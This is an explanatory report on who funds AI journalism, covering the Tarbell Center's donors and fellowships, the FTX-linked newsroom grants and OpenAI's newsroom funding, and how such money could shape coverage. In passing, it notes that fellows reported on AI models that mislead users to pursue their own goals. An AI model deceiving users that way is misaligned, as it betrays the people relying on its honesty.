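# Philanthropic funding of AI journalism and conflicts of interest

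## Who pays for AI journalism, and when is that a conflict of interest?

Foundations and wealthy donors give money to news organisations and individual reporters to cover artificial intelligence. Philanthropy has funded reporting on health, climate and education for decades. Funding AI coverage is more awkward because several of the largest donors hold strong views about how dangerous the technology is, and some have owned shares in the companies that reporters write about.

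Most of the argument concerns two cases. In the first, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put money into several newsrooms in 2022, shortly before FTX collapsed. The second is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains reporters, pays for their placements in newsrooms and gives grants for AI reporting. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, the foundation that manages donations from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is a major funder of the AI safety movement, the researchers, campaigners and donors who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It also has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruist donors prioritize AI risk.

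### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money or loyalty to a cause, could distort professional judgement, whether or not it does. The idea draws heavily on medical ethics. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished a professional's primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, from secondary ones such as income. A reporter's primary interest is getting the story right. A reporter can have a conflict and still report fairly, so pointing one out is not an accusation of bias. Strictly speaking, the conflict belongs to the reporter or editor whose judgement readers rely on, not to the donor. Donors are entitled to have their own aims, but a conflict arises when a newsroom covers what a donor cares about and also needs that donor's continued funding.

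A donor's interest may be financial or ideological. A donor with a financial interest owns shares in a company under coverage and gains or loses money as the share price changes. A donor with an ideological interest wants a policy outcome, such as the adoption or rejection of a licensing system for the most powerful AI models. Rules tend to concentrate on money, and Thompson's practical reason for this was that money is easier to measure. A shareholding has a size and a date of sale, but there is no comparable way to measure a conviction that AI could kill everyone. People who hold that conviction will sincerely describe it as concern for the public.

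One donor can have both interests, and they can conflict. Someone who owns part of an AI company and also wants AI companies regulated has reasons both to dislike and to fund harsh coverage of that company. In November 2026, the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit that trains journalists, released a free toolkit to help journalism funders manage conflicts of interest, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*.

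Newsrooms accept outside money mainly because they are short of their own. In a 2025 appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center argued that most outlets lack reliable revenue, that investigations of AI companies or lobbying take more time than editors can spare, and that even an engaged technology desk will drift towards covering model releases and funding deals. Tarbell was raising money when it made this case, but newsrooms are losing jobs. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it did not have to pay, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It is not unusual for a nonprofit to cover a reporter's pay. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, reimburses local outlets for a reporter's salary, up to $80,000 plus a benefits stipend, during a year-long investigation.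 But ProPublica is itself a newsroom and supports stories that the local outlets propose, whereas Tarbell was set up to support coverage of AI and has its own views on the subject.

### From donor to reporter to newsroom

Tarbell states those views openly. In its 2025 appeal, it described a future in which journalists treat AI with at least the urgency of climate change and every major newsroom has a team that deeply understands the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI. It said coverage was weak partly because journalists themselves doubted that such risks exist or could arrive within 20 years. This is an ideological interest in the sense above, but it is compatible with a lot of ordinary good reporting. In the same appeal, Tarbell also called for work that holds companies to their safety promises and exposes corporate lobbying.

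Tarbell is an intermediary, an organisation that takes money from donors and passes it to reporters or newsrooms. Its best-known programme is the fellowship. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page for 2027–28, applicants complete a work test and an interview with Tarbell before they meet newsrooms. Successful applicants spend about three months in full-time remote training in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, followed by a week together at a summit. They then work as reporters in a host newsroom from September to May, with another year possible. Salaries range from $75,000 to $120,000, and from $115,000 to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. The previous round's call, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, offered ordinary fellows $60,000 to $80,000.

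The Washington Examiner counted seven fellows in the programme in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and Tarbell planned for 20 in 2026. Hosts have included Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian, NBC News, The Verge, The Information, the Los Angeles Times and the South China Morning Post. More recent partners include NPR, CBS News, CNBC and USA Today.

Once placed, fellows answer to the host's editors, and their work goes through the host's usual fact-checking. Tarbell's stated policy is that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the news organisations it funds (summarised in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). A firewall here is a rule that funders may not assign, review or edit the journalism they pay for.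 Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* adopts the Institute for Nonprofit News's standard version, under which the newsroom keeps full authority over content and donors have no right to review it.

Rules like these protect individual stories, but Tarbell can still decide who gets into the pool that newsrooms choose from, what the three months of training contain, and which subjects its grants favour. Whether those choices affect what gets published is a separate empirical question. The separation between Tarbell and the newsroom also cannot apply in the same way to Transformer, a newsletter about AI for policymakers and people in the industry, which Tarbell founded and ran in-house at the time of the 2025 appeal.

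Some grants go directly to news outlets. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth", the Washington Examiner reported. The Argument has since also covered AI.

### The funding record

The most detailed public tally is *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in Trace, a database of AI safety grants run by the charitable funding platform Manifund. It lists 17 grants from 2022 to 2026.

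| Donor | Amount | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 5 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 3 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 1 |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1 |
| Seven smaller donors | $39,193 | 7 |
| **Total** | **$25,993,457** | **17** |

Coefficient's share is 89%. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, accounts for another 8%. His latest gift, $807,000 in September 2026, went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking programme he finances.

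The total is slightly off in both directions. Six of the small gifts came through Manifund and add up to $28,650, exactly the sum that Tarbell says it returned in September 2026. It did so because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who once ran FTX's sister trading firm. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists seven donors missing from Trace, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and ACX Grants. Unless one of those gifts was very large, Coefficient still supplies close to 90% of the money.

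Coefficient's five grants are harder to account for. In 2023 Open Philanthropy announced $575,000 for Training for Good, the organisation that then ran the fellowship. The foundation filed this under building up the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, and not under journalism, which says something about why it was interested. It later raised the sum to $999,000, in February 2025, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. Grants of $816,000 in 2024 and $2,888,000 in 2025 followed. Together these three come to $4.7 million, which leaves about $18.4 million in two other grants. (With the original 2023 figure, the remainder would be $18.8 million.)

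That remainder was calculated by subtraction, so it doesn't show what the two grants were for or when they arrived, but it is about four fifths of everything Trace credits to Coefficient. Tarbell's plans offer a clue to the timing. In September 2025 it was seeking $6.4 million and proposed a $500,000 pilot of grants to newsrooms. A year later it was offering newsrooms $10 million. A very large gift in between would explain the change, though this is a guess.

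Press coverage of Tarbell has given much smaller numbers, partly because reporters relied on the ranges in which Tarbell lists its donors. The Washington Examiner could say only that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and it reported the same range for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute's latest tax return at the time covered only the period up to the end of 2023 and did not show the gift. The two unexplained Coefficient grants may also be too recent for earlier articles to have included them.

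### The $10 million fund

Tani (2026) broke the news of the fund in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* on October 4, 2026, and described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. The money is due to reach newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reported from the announcement that the first two awards both involve NPR, the US public radio network. "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly video show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR, receives $480,000. NPR's Power and Influence team receives $250,000 to expand its coverage of AI, money and politics. Together, the two awards are 7% of the pledge. Applications for the rest are open until December 11, 2026, with priority for subjects such as accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign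 finance, AI policy, AI in China and the effect of AI on jobs. Recipients make their own editorial decisions.

Abu-Fadel compares the pledge with roughly $400,000 in grants over the previous four years, made in awards of $1,000 to $20,000. New awards will usually be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few may reach millions. The increase is real, but the four-year total is hard to interpret. Tarbell's 2025 appeal gave $400,000 as the *annual* size of its grants programme, so either nearly all of the four-year total was awarded in one year or one of the figures is wrong. The total must also exclude fellows' pay, since sixteen fellows at the $70,000 maximum then on offer would cost $1.1 million in a single year.

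The larger change may be in who receives the money. A freelancer with a $10,000 grant finishes the article and moves on, but a newsroom that hires people on a $250,000 grant has to replace the money when it runs out, and Tarbell is the obvious place to ask. The grant can therefore give an editor a secondary interest even if nobody asks to see a draft.

### Shares in Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the leading AI companies that Tarbell wants reporters to hold to account. Tarbell's two largest donors were both early investors in it. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Any remaining shares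 from the 2021 round are therefore worth far more than the two men paid for them.

It is less certain what happened to Moskovitz's stake. Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic and of AI safety groups, alleged in a social media post in September that Moskovitz had put it into Good Ventures, the foundation he and Tuna launched in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Open Philanthropy began as the foundation's giving vehicle, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, the newsletter that Tarbell founded. Bass (2026) says the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that they make up most of the foundation's portfolio.

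These numbers come from an opponent, in a post that also demands a Congressional investigation. They can be checked in principle, because US private foundations must list their investments in public tax returns. Anthropic's prospectus would be less useful, because a prospectus has to name outside shareholders only if they own more than 5%, and $7.7 billion is about 0.5% of the company.

If Bass is right about the shares, Moskovitz could not pocket the gains, so he would not have the most familiar kind of financial interest. But a rising share price would still give Good Ventures more to give away, so organisations that depend on Coefficient grants, including Tarbell, would have an indirect financial interest because they could hope for more funding. Bass goes much further and describes a cycle in which Anthropic's money pays for alarm about AI and the alarm makes Anthropic richer. The shareholding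 alone cannot establish that. Tarbell's own priorities also fit the theory poorly, since they include investigating companies like Anthropic, although the better test would be what its fellows and grantees have published about the company.

Less is known about Tallinn, who led the 2021 round. It is unclear how much of his stake from that round he has kept, sold or given away. This matters because he is still giving to Tarbell.

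Some of the ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has joined the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. FTX also invested in Anthropic, but its $500 million stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers.

### Money from AI companies

AI companies also give to newsrooms directly, which makes their interest easier to see than when the money comes through a foundation. In 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced $5 million in cash for the American Journalism Project, which funds local news. In September 2026, it added $10 million to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which also supports local journalism. Half of that is cash and half is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to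 Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Microsoft matched OpenAI's original contribution in 2024 and has not decided whether to renew.

The Lenfest money pays for AI engineers, whereas Tarbell's pays for AI reporters. The programme has put full-time engineers into 11 US news organisations for two years each, where they build tools such as a chatbot that searches The Philadelphia Inquirer's archive. The Inquirer also processed more than 270,000 old images at about five cents apiece, and its technology chief was glad to cover the roughly $13,500 bill with OpenAI's credits. The programme pays nobody to write about OpenAI, so its route to coverage is less direct than Tarbell's. But OpenAI has a plain financial interest, and the newsrooms that come to rely on its credits are also supposed to report on it. The amounts are comparable, with $5 million in cash from OpenAI in this one round and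 $10 million that Tarbell means to distribute over about 15 months.

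## What happened to the FTX money given to Vox and other newsrooms?

Most of the FTX-linked money reached newsrooms in 2022, and by the end of that year several of them were deciding how to get rid of it. Critics complained that newsrooms depended on a donor they also covered, failed to check him before taking his money, and held money that turned out to be stolen. A newsroom can have any one of these problems without the others. The Vox grant is the most closely connected to AI coverage because it went to a section that writes about AI.

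### Future Perfect before the grant

On October 15, 2018, Vox launched Future Perfect, a section that would use effective altruism to decide what to cover. Dylan Matthews, a senior correspondent, and Elbert Ventura, an editor, led it. Kelsey Piper was one of its first writers. The Rockefeller Foundation paid $380,000 over 14 months to get it started, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018).

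Future Perfect's link to effective altruism was public. In a 2019 talk to an effective altruist audience, also titled *Future Perfect*, Piper said that she, Matthews and Vox co-founder Ezra Klein were all effective altruists. She insisted that the section was a journalistic project with editorial independence, and said it would report in detail if GiveWell, the charity evaluator to which it directed readers, turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts. By then the section had published long articles on why people might worry about AI, as well as news about the field. The second season of its podcast was about how donors change the movements they fund, sometimes for the worse.

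So the section was writing about AI risk nearly three years before Bankman-Fried's foundation gave it anything.

### The $200,000 grant

In August 2022, Building a Stronger Future, the family foundation of Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe, awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023. Two accounts describe the project's subject differently, and neither mentions AI. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* quotes the phrase "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress" as a description of Future Perfect as a whole, but it fits the project better. A Washington Post story, carried by Anchorage Daily News as *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022), gives the subject as climate change, global poverty and other challenges facing society.

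FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and Vox put the project on hold. In an article on the collapse, Matthews told readers that Future Perfect was discussing how to do the most good with the money. He thought giving it back was complicated because it might not reach the people who had lost money. By December 19, a week after police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried, Vox had spent $14,000 and decided to give the remaining $186,000 to a restitution fund, if and when someone created one.

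Mediaite, citing a report by CNN's Oliver Darcy, quotes Vox as saying that the $14,000 "was suspended", which suggests that Vox froze that part of the grant. "Suspended" is almost certainly a mistake for "expended". Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* quotes the same statement with "expended", and the Post also reported that the money had been spent.

It is unclear whether Vox ever handed over the $186,000. Waiting for a dedicated restitution fund made sense in December 2022 but less so later, because other recipients were able to return their money through the bankruptcy. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, had returned its grant to the FTX estate by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs, according to its *Funding from FTX*.

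The claim that this grant compromised Vox's AI reporting is weak. The project was about bottlenecks to innovation, apparently not AI, and any overlap between the two is speculative. Vox stopped the project before the year it was due to run, and only $14,000 was spent. A critic could argue instead that the award made the section friendlier to all of Bankman-Fried's causes, including AI safety. That argument would need evidence that the section's AI coverage changed after August 2022, and its interest in AI was already well established by then.

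### How Future Perfect covered its donor

Future Perfect's coverage of Bankman-Fried himself is a better reason for concern. Piper interviewed him in May 2022, three months before the award. It is unclear whether the foundation and Vox were already discussing money.

A few days after the bankruptcy, Piper questioned Bankman-Fried by direct message on Twitter, and she published screenshots of much of the exchange the next day. He agreed that his talk about ethics had been largely a front and dismissed regulators with an obscenity. He also defended FTX's claim that it never invested customers' deposits as "factually accurate", because his trading firm, Alameda Research, had used the money. He then asked her to take the article down, but she left it up. At his fraud trial in October 2023, prosecutors showed the messages to the jury over his lawyers' objections, as Molly White reported in *The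 FTX trial, day eleven*. His lawyers described Piper as someone he had known for a decade and considered a friend. Vox said that, apart from the May interview, the two had interacted directly only a few times, several years earlier.

Piper defended the article in *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote that she had gone over the rules for speaking on the record with Bankman-Fried in May, and had emailed him from her Vox account to tell him she was writing about the conversation. She conceded that she had taken less care with him than she would with most people, because about $10 billion was missing. Some readers thought her casual tone had misled him, while others thought she had been too friendly. She wrote that "it is not my job to protect EA" in response to the suggestion that he might have expected gentler treatment from a fellow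 effective altruist.

The article was plainly unfavourable to him, but it is poor evidence on whether the grant had any influence, because by mid-November the foundation had nothing left to offer. Anyone checking whether the grant softened coverage would have to compare what Future Perfect published about him between the award in August and the collapse in November with what it published before.

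Vox disclosed the grant in its coverage of the collapse. Fox News' *Charlie Gasparino on FTX founder* quotes the disclosure, which said that the FTX founder's family foundation had "awarded Vox’s Future Perfect a grant for a 2023 reporting project" and that the project was on pause. It did not give the amount. Matthews's article gave the amount and the month, and explained that under the terms of the grant Future Perfect owned its content and kept its editorial independence. It is harder to establish whether articles from before the collapse, where readers most needed a disclosure, carried a similar one.

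Critics quoted by Fox News still faulted Vox for a headline that called one of Bankman-Fried's later interviews a "mesmerizing spectacle". They thought Vox was helping him distract from the fraud. The complaint about the headline is fair, but plenty of outlets with no FTX money also treated his interviews as a show.

### ProPublica, The Intercept and Semafor

Vox's grant was one of the smaller ones. Building a Stronger Future promised about $9.8 million to the first four recipients below and had paid about $2.9 million by the time it stopped. Bankman-Fried invested his own money in Semafor.

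| Recipient | Promised | Received | Last known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox's Future Perfect | $200,000 | $200,000 | Spent $14,000; promised the rest to a restitution fund |
| ProPublica | $5 million | $1.6 million | Agreed in November 2023 to return it to the FTX debtors |
| The Intercept | $4 million | $500,000 | Still undecided in December 2022 |
| Law and Justice Journalism Project | about $630,000 | about $630,000 | Spent mostly on supporting journalists |
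| Semafor | about $10 million (investment) | about $10 million | Announced a buyout in January 2023 |

ProPublica's grant, announced in February 2022, was for investigations into COVID-19, biosecurity and preparation for future pandemics. The newsroom planned to hire seven people with it, including a team leader, an editor and three reporters. When FTX failed, ProPublica told its staff that the foundation had put the remaining payments, due in April 2023 and April 2024, on hold while it assessed its finances, as Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported. The first move was therefore the foundation's, although the Post credited ProPublica with suspending the grant. On December 20, ProPublica ended the relationship and moved the $1.6 million into a separate account until a court or other authority decided who should have it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022).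 It promised to continue the reporting with other money. ProPublica (2022) later added to its original announcement that it had reached an agreement with the FTX debtors in November 2023. (Defector's article has ProPublica receiving $5 million with $10 million to come, which is wrong.)

The main problem here was holding tainted money, and ProPublica handled it well. The grant also created some risk of dependence, because pandemic preparedness was a favourite cause of effective altruist donors and a team hired on a three-year grant still relies on the donor for two more payments after the first. But there is no evidence in the record that this affected a story.

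The Intercept's grant was also for pandemic and biosafety coverage. It had received $500,000 in September 2022 and was due another $250,000 that December and $3.25 million over the following two years. On November 11, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, The Intercept published an article on Oregon congressional races that discussed the more than $10 million effort by Bankman-Fried and a Democratic campaign committee to get an effective altruist candidate nominated. The article did not disclose the grant. The Intercept told Defector that this was a mistake, and it added editor's notes to its articles mentioning Bankman-Fried, including those published before the grant. It also said its coverage of his politics had been consistently critical, and the Oregon article was unflattering to him.

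The Intercept was covering its donor's political spending while expecting another $3.5 million from him. That is a conflict of interest whatever the tone of the article, and readers could not take it into account because nobody told them. Losing the money left "a significant hole in our budget", The Intercept said in a fundraising email, and in late December it was still deciding what to do with the $500,000.

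Semafor, a news start-up, raised $25 million in its first funding round. Bankman-Fried supplied roughly $10 million, which made him the largest outside backer, according to The Daily Upside's *Semafor Contemplates What to Do With SBF's Money*. He held no shares because the deal was a "simple agreement for future equity", in which an investor pays now for a right to shares later. Semafor expected his interest to convert into a passive stake of less than 10%, which implies that the company would be worth more than $100 million by then.

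Semafor was less exposed than The Intercept in one respect, because Bankman-Fried had already paid for his investment and could not threaten to withhold next year's grant. But he had provided 40% of its starting money and stood to profit from its success. Semafor had the right to buy back the interest of an investor who committed crimes or otherwise damaged the business. In early December 2022 it was waiting for guidance from the authorities. In January 2023 its chief executive, Justin Smith, said it planned to buy back Bankman-Fried's interest and set the money aside, according to Reuters' *Media startup Semafor plans buyout of Sam Bankman-Fried's investment*. It is unclear whether Semafor completed the purchase.

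The clearest financial conflicts were in the cryptocurrency press. Axios reported that The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, had not disclosed Bankman-Fried's investment before it became public in December 2022 and had no plans to return the money. In November 2021, Alameda, a cryptocurrency trading firm, had invested $3.56 million in BlockBeats News at a valuation of $12 million, and $5 million in Odaily News, a Chinese cryptocurrency site, at a valuation of $20 million. Those sums would buy between a fifth and a third of each company. A stake that large gives a trading firm an obvious interest in what a cryptocurrency news site publishes, far more direct than anything in the Vox grant.

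### Should they have known?

Chris Roush, then dean of communications at Quinnipiac University, told the Post that the newsrooms should have looked harder at their donor, given how volatile and opaque the cryptocurrency industry was. Richard Tofel, a former president of ProPublica, told the paper that nobody at the time seemed to doubt that Bankman-Fried was enormously rich. Both have a point. Professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts had missed the fraud, so a newsroom's fundraising staff were unlikely to find it.

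The newsrooms could still have turned the money down. The FTX Future Fund, another of Bankman-Fried's giving programmes, offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes research and data on global problems. Our World in Data's founder told Kahn that its board rejected the offer after due diligence and other checks. This shows that a careful recipient could decide against a very large grant before the collapse. It does not prove that anyone could have detected the fraud, because the founder did not say what the checks had found. None of the newsrooms has publicly described similar checks.

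It is also hard to say how much of the newsrooms' money was stolen, because nobody seems to have published a tracing of the grants. For FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, an accounting professor traced specific payments and calculated at the trial that at least $384 million must have come from customers, White reported. The defence objected that dollars in a pooled account are interchangeable. ProPublica set its grant money aside because some of Bankman-Fried's gains "may have come from fraudulent activities".

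Defector, a worker-owned site, complained that newsrooms had come to see begging from the very rich as their best hope of staying open, but it rejected the idea that Bankman-Fried had bought anyone's loyalty. The Law and Justice Journalism Project, which helps reporters cover the criminal legal system, is the clearest example of dependence on a wealthy donor. Bankman-Fried's foundation was its only funder in its first year, and when the foundation collapsed, the project had to look for entirely new funding.

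### Tarbell's break with Manifund

Nearly four years later, Tarbell returned its Manifund donations over a much weaker link to FTX. Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, who had pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. In a notice posted on September 24, 2026, Tarbell gave the hiring as its only reason and said it would not advertise or accept funding on the platform again.

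None of the 2022 complaints applies to these donations, which had no known connection to FTX and predated the hiring. Tarbell was protecting its reputation at little cost, since the sum was about 0.1% of the roughly $26 million in its recorded grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also offered to match donations to the appeal dollar for dollar, and it is unclear from the notice whether Tarbell kept any matching money.

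The returned donations appear to include $10,000 that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended through Manifund. He explained in a comment on the Tarbell Center's appeal that several of its journalists had contacted him for articles and often asked better questions than their senior colleagues. A donation arranged by one of the fellows' sources is a more direct conflict than a funding platform's choice of employee, but Tarbell did not give it as a reason for returning the money.

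## Does AI safety money shape what reporters write?

FTX-linked money passed through newsrooms too quickly to have much effect on how they covered AI. Tarbell has supported reporters since 2022, so there is far more published work to judge it by. Critics say Tarbell doesn't need to tell anyone what to write because it picks the reporters and the subjects. They seldom allege that it gives such instructions.

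### An older argument about Washington

The best-known criticism of this kind of funding concerned policy staff in Washington, not journalists. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators leading the work on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had one of these fellows. So did Richard Blumenthal, an influential Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and the federal government.

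Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which funded fellows in the Senate (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such placements a conflict of interest because fellows could end up writing laws that matter to their funders. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports Horizon's response that it has no particular policy goals and does not screen applicants for ideology.

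Tarbell's fellowship works in much the same way. The critics of 2023 feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies now. By 2025, the loudest complaints about the same foundation's money came from allies of the AI industry, who thought it was turning the press against those companies. Both groups are unlikely to be right about whom the money helps. A reporter's work is also easier to examine than a Senate aide's, because it is published under a byline, while aides do most of their work in private.

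### What critics say about the fellows

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner reviewed articles by that year's fellows and reported that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Its examples included articles on chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, models that mislead users to further their own goals, cheating, bigoted output and the energy use of data centres.

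The review gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters, so it cannot show that they wrote about these subjects unusually often. The subjects it listed also don't fit the theory well. Technology reporters routinely cover cheating, bigotry and electricity bills, and these concerns do not distinguish effective altruists from other critics of AI. Only the stories about deceptive models are close to the movement's main concerns. The Examiner played down the fellows' positive stories because, it argued, negative headlines attract more readers. If that is true, every newsroom has a commercial reason to run negative stories about AI, whether or not it has Tarbell fellows.

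A few weeks later, Tani gave a more measured verdict. He credited fellows with interesting work and real scoops, but advised editors to think twice before taking in reporters paid by an outside group "with an ideological point of view", at a time of record low trust in the media. Semafor itself had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025, then ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani gave no reason, so the episode is little evidence for or against the programme. He also asked a leading expert on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

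The bluntest and most partisan criticism comes from Dossier, a website hostile to AI regulation. Its article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is named for the average grant Dossier says Tarbell pays per article it supports. According to Dossier, a panel scores the applications and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Dossier argues that choosing which pitches are worth thousands of dollars is an exercise of editorial power, even before anything is published. The article also calls the reporters "deployed ideologues" without offering evidence about any of them, but its argument about selection is a good one and does not depend on that label.

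### What a firewall can stop

Funding could affect coverage in at least five ways. A funder could tell reporters what to write, choose which reporters to fund, or choose which subjects they cover. Reporters could also guess what the funder wants and write accordingly, or come to depend on the funder for their next job. An editorial firewall prohibits only the first of these.

No critic has produced an example of Tarbell or its donors instructing a reporter. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving said that it had no involvement in coverage decisions, and that its view of AI as a technology with enormous potential and some unprecedented risks was common sense. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media confirmed that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, but none would discuss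 it on the record.

These replies are credible, but they deal with an allegation that the more careful critics are not making.

### Choosing people

The Washington Examiner quoted Tarbell as saying it screens applicants for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, Tarbell said a key reason for journalists' scepticism about severe AI risks was that few of them had engaged deeply with the evidence. If Tarbell thinks that understanding AI makes people less sceptical of these risks, a test of understanding could favour applicants who share its views, even if the interviewers are fair.

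Tarbell's recruitment material raises a similar worry. In a notice for the 2026 fellowship, addressed to effective altruists, Tarbell described the ideal applicant as someone who wants a career in journalism and is thinking deeply about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Experience in AI governance, technical research or journalism would help but was not required. Tarbell argued that journalism matters because reporters can lead the public debate, get people to engage with specific policy proposals and hold AI companies to account. Many reporters would share the last of these aims, but getting people to engage with specific policy proposals is closer to a campaigner's motive.

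A Tarbell employee gave a fuller account in a post recruiting colleagues to run the fellowship. Writing in a personal capacity, the employee said that Tarbell is not an advocacy organisation and often funds reporting it disagrees with, and discouraged applications from anyone who would find enforced neutrality frustrating. The employee also explained why Tarbell prefers old, prestigious outlets: most people still believe a major newspaper when it reports that something happened, and that trust is worth appreciating and using to do good. The employee added that anyone confident that humanity could get through the arrival of advanced AI without involving the public should work somewhere else.

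At least one person inside Tarbell sees neutral reporting as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. These goals are compatible, because someone who thinks the facts are alarming will expect accurate reporting to alarm people. If the funding influences coverage, it is therefore more likely to affect how many stories newsrooms run about AI risk than the slant of a particular story.

Donors also treat the money as support for a movement. Open Philanthropy classified its 2023 grant as building the community that works on catastrophic risks, and Manifund's Trace database lists Tarbell under "AI safety fieldbuilding" and "AI governance, policy, and advocacy". A supporter who gave $1,000 wrote that publicly validating ideas such as misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, can make people worry about risks that most still regard as science fiction. These statements and classifications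 are good evidence of what donors hope for, but they do not show whether fellows deliver it.

The main safeguard is that newsrooms interview the candidates themselves and can turn down a zealot. But they cannot hire any sceptics Tarbell has already rejected, and only Tarbell knows how many there have been.

### Choosing subjects

Tarbell awards its reporting grants to specific pitches, so it has more direct influence over subjects than it does through the fellowship. One donor, the Future of Life Institute, described the purpose of these grants in its grant notice, *Tarbell* (2025), as original reporting on "current & future harms from AI". It is unclear whether the institute asked for the emphasis on harms or was repeating Tarbell's own description. Either way, the institute did not assign any stories, so it did not breach the editorial firewall.

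Tarbell's published priorities have varied. *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2025) listed among the priorities investigations of leading AI companies and "potential harms", and work on how AI might reshape society "(or not)". The Tarbell Center's own call, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, suggested stories about AI workers' concerns over their employers and about corporate lobbying, but was open to pitches on anything else. Harm was no longer a separate heading in the round that closed in March 2026, for which I-79 Media's *AI Reporting Grants at Tarbell Centre* listed six areas: accountability reporting on the leading companies, policy and politics, explainers and analysis, governments and militaries, the effects on labour, and China.

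The list leaves out medicine, science and education, where a reporter might most easily find AI doing some good. A story about a useful AI diagnosis might qualify as an explainer. But the list makes it cheaper for a newsroom to investigate an AI company than to investigate whether an AI treatment works.

Such a subsidy does not necessarily distort coverage. If newsrooms neglect investigations of AI companies, as Tarbell argues, the grants correct an imbalance. Critics think the press is already too gloomy about AI, in which case the grants worsen the imbalance. Who is right depends on how much attention AI risk deserves, and Tarbell and its critics disagree about that.

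Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who shares many of Tarbell's worries about AI, said in a November 2025 review on Manifund's database that he was not sure the field needed more investment, since he never had trouble finding technology reporting. He also said, approvingly, that Tarbell sponsors "article placement" at a reasonable price, which is how a public relations firm would describe the work.

### Guessing what the funder wants

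A reporter can anticipate a funder's wishes without any contact. Tarbell has published its hopes for the field, one of which is that expert reporters will recognise "warning shots" (incidents that give early evidence of serious danger) and convey them to decision-makers with suitable urgency. A fellow writing up a worrying experiment can easily infer that Tarbell would rather see it treated as important than as a curiosity. Documents can't establish whether this affects anyone's copy, since even the reporter might not notice the effect.

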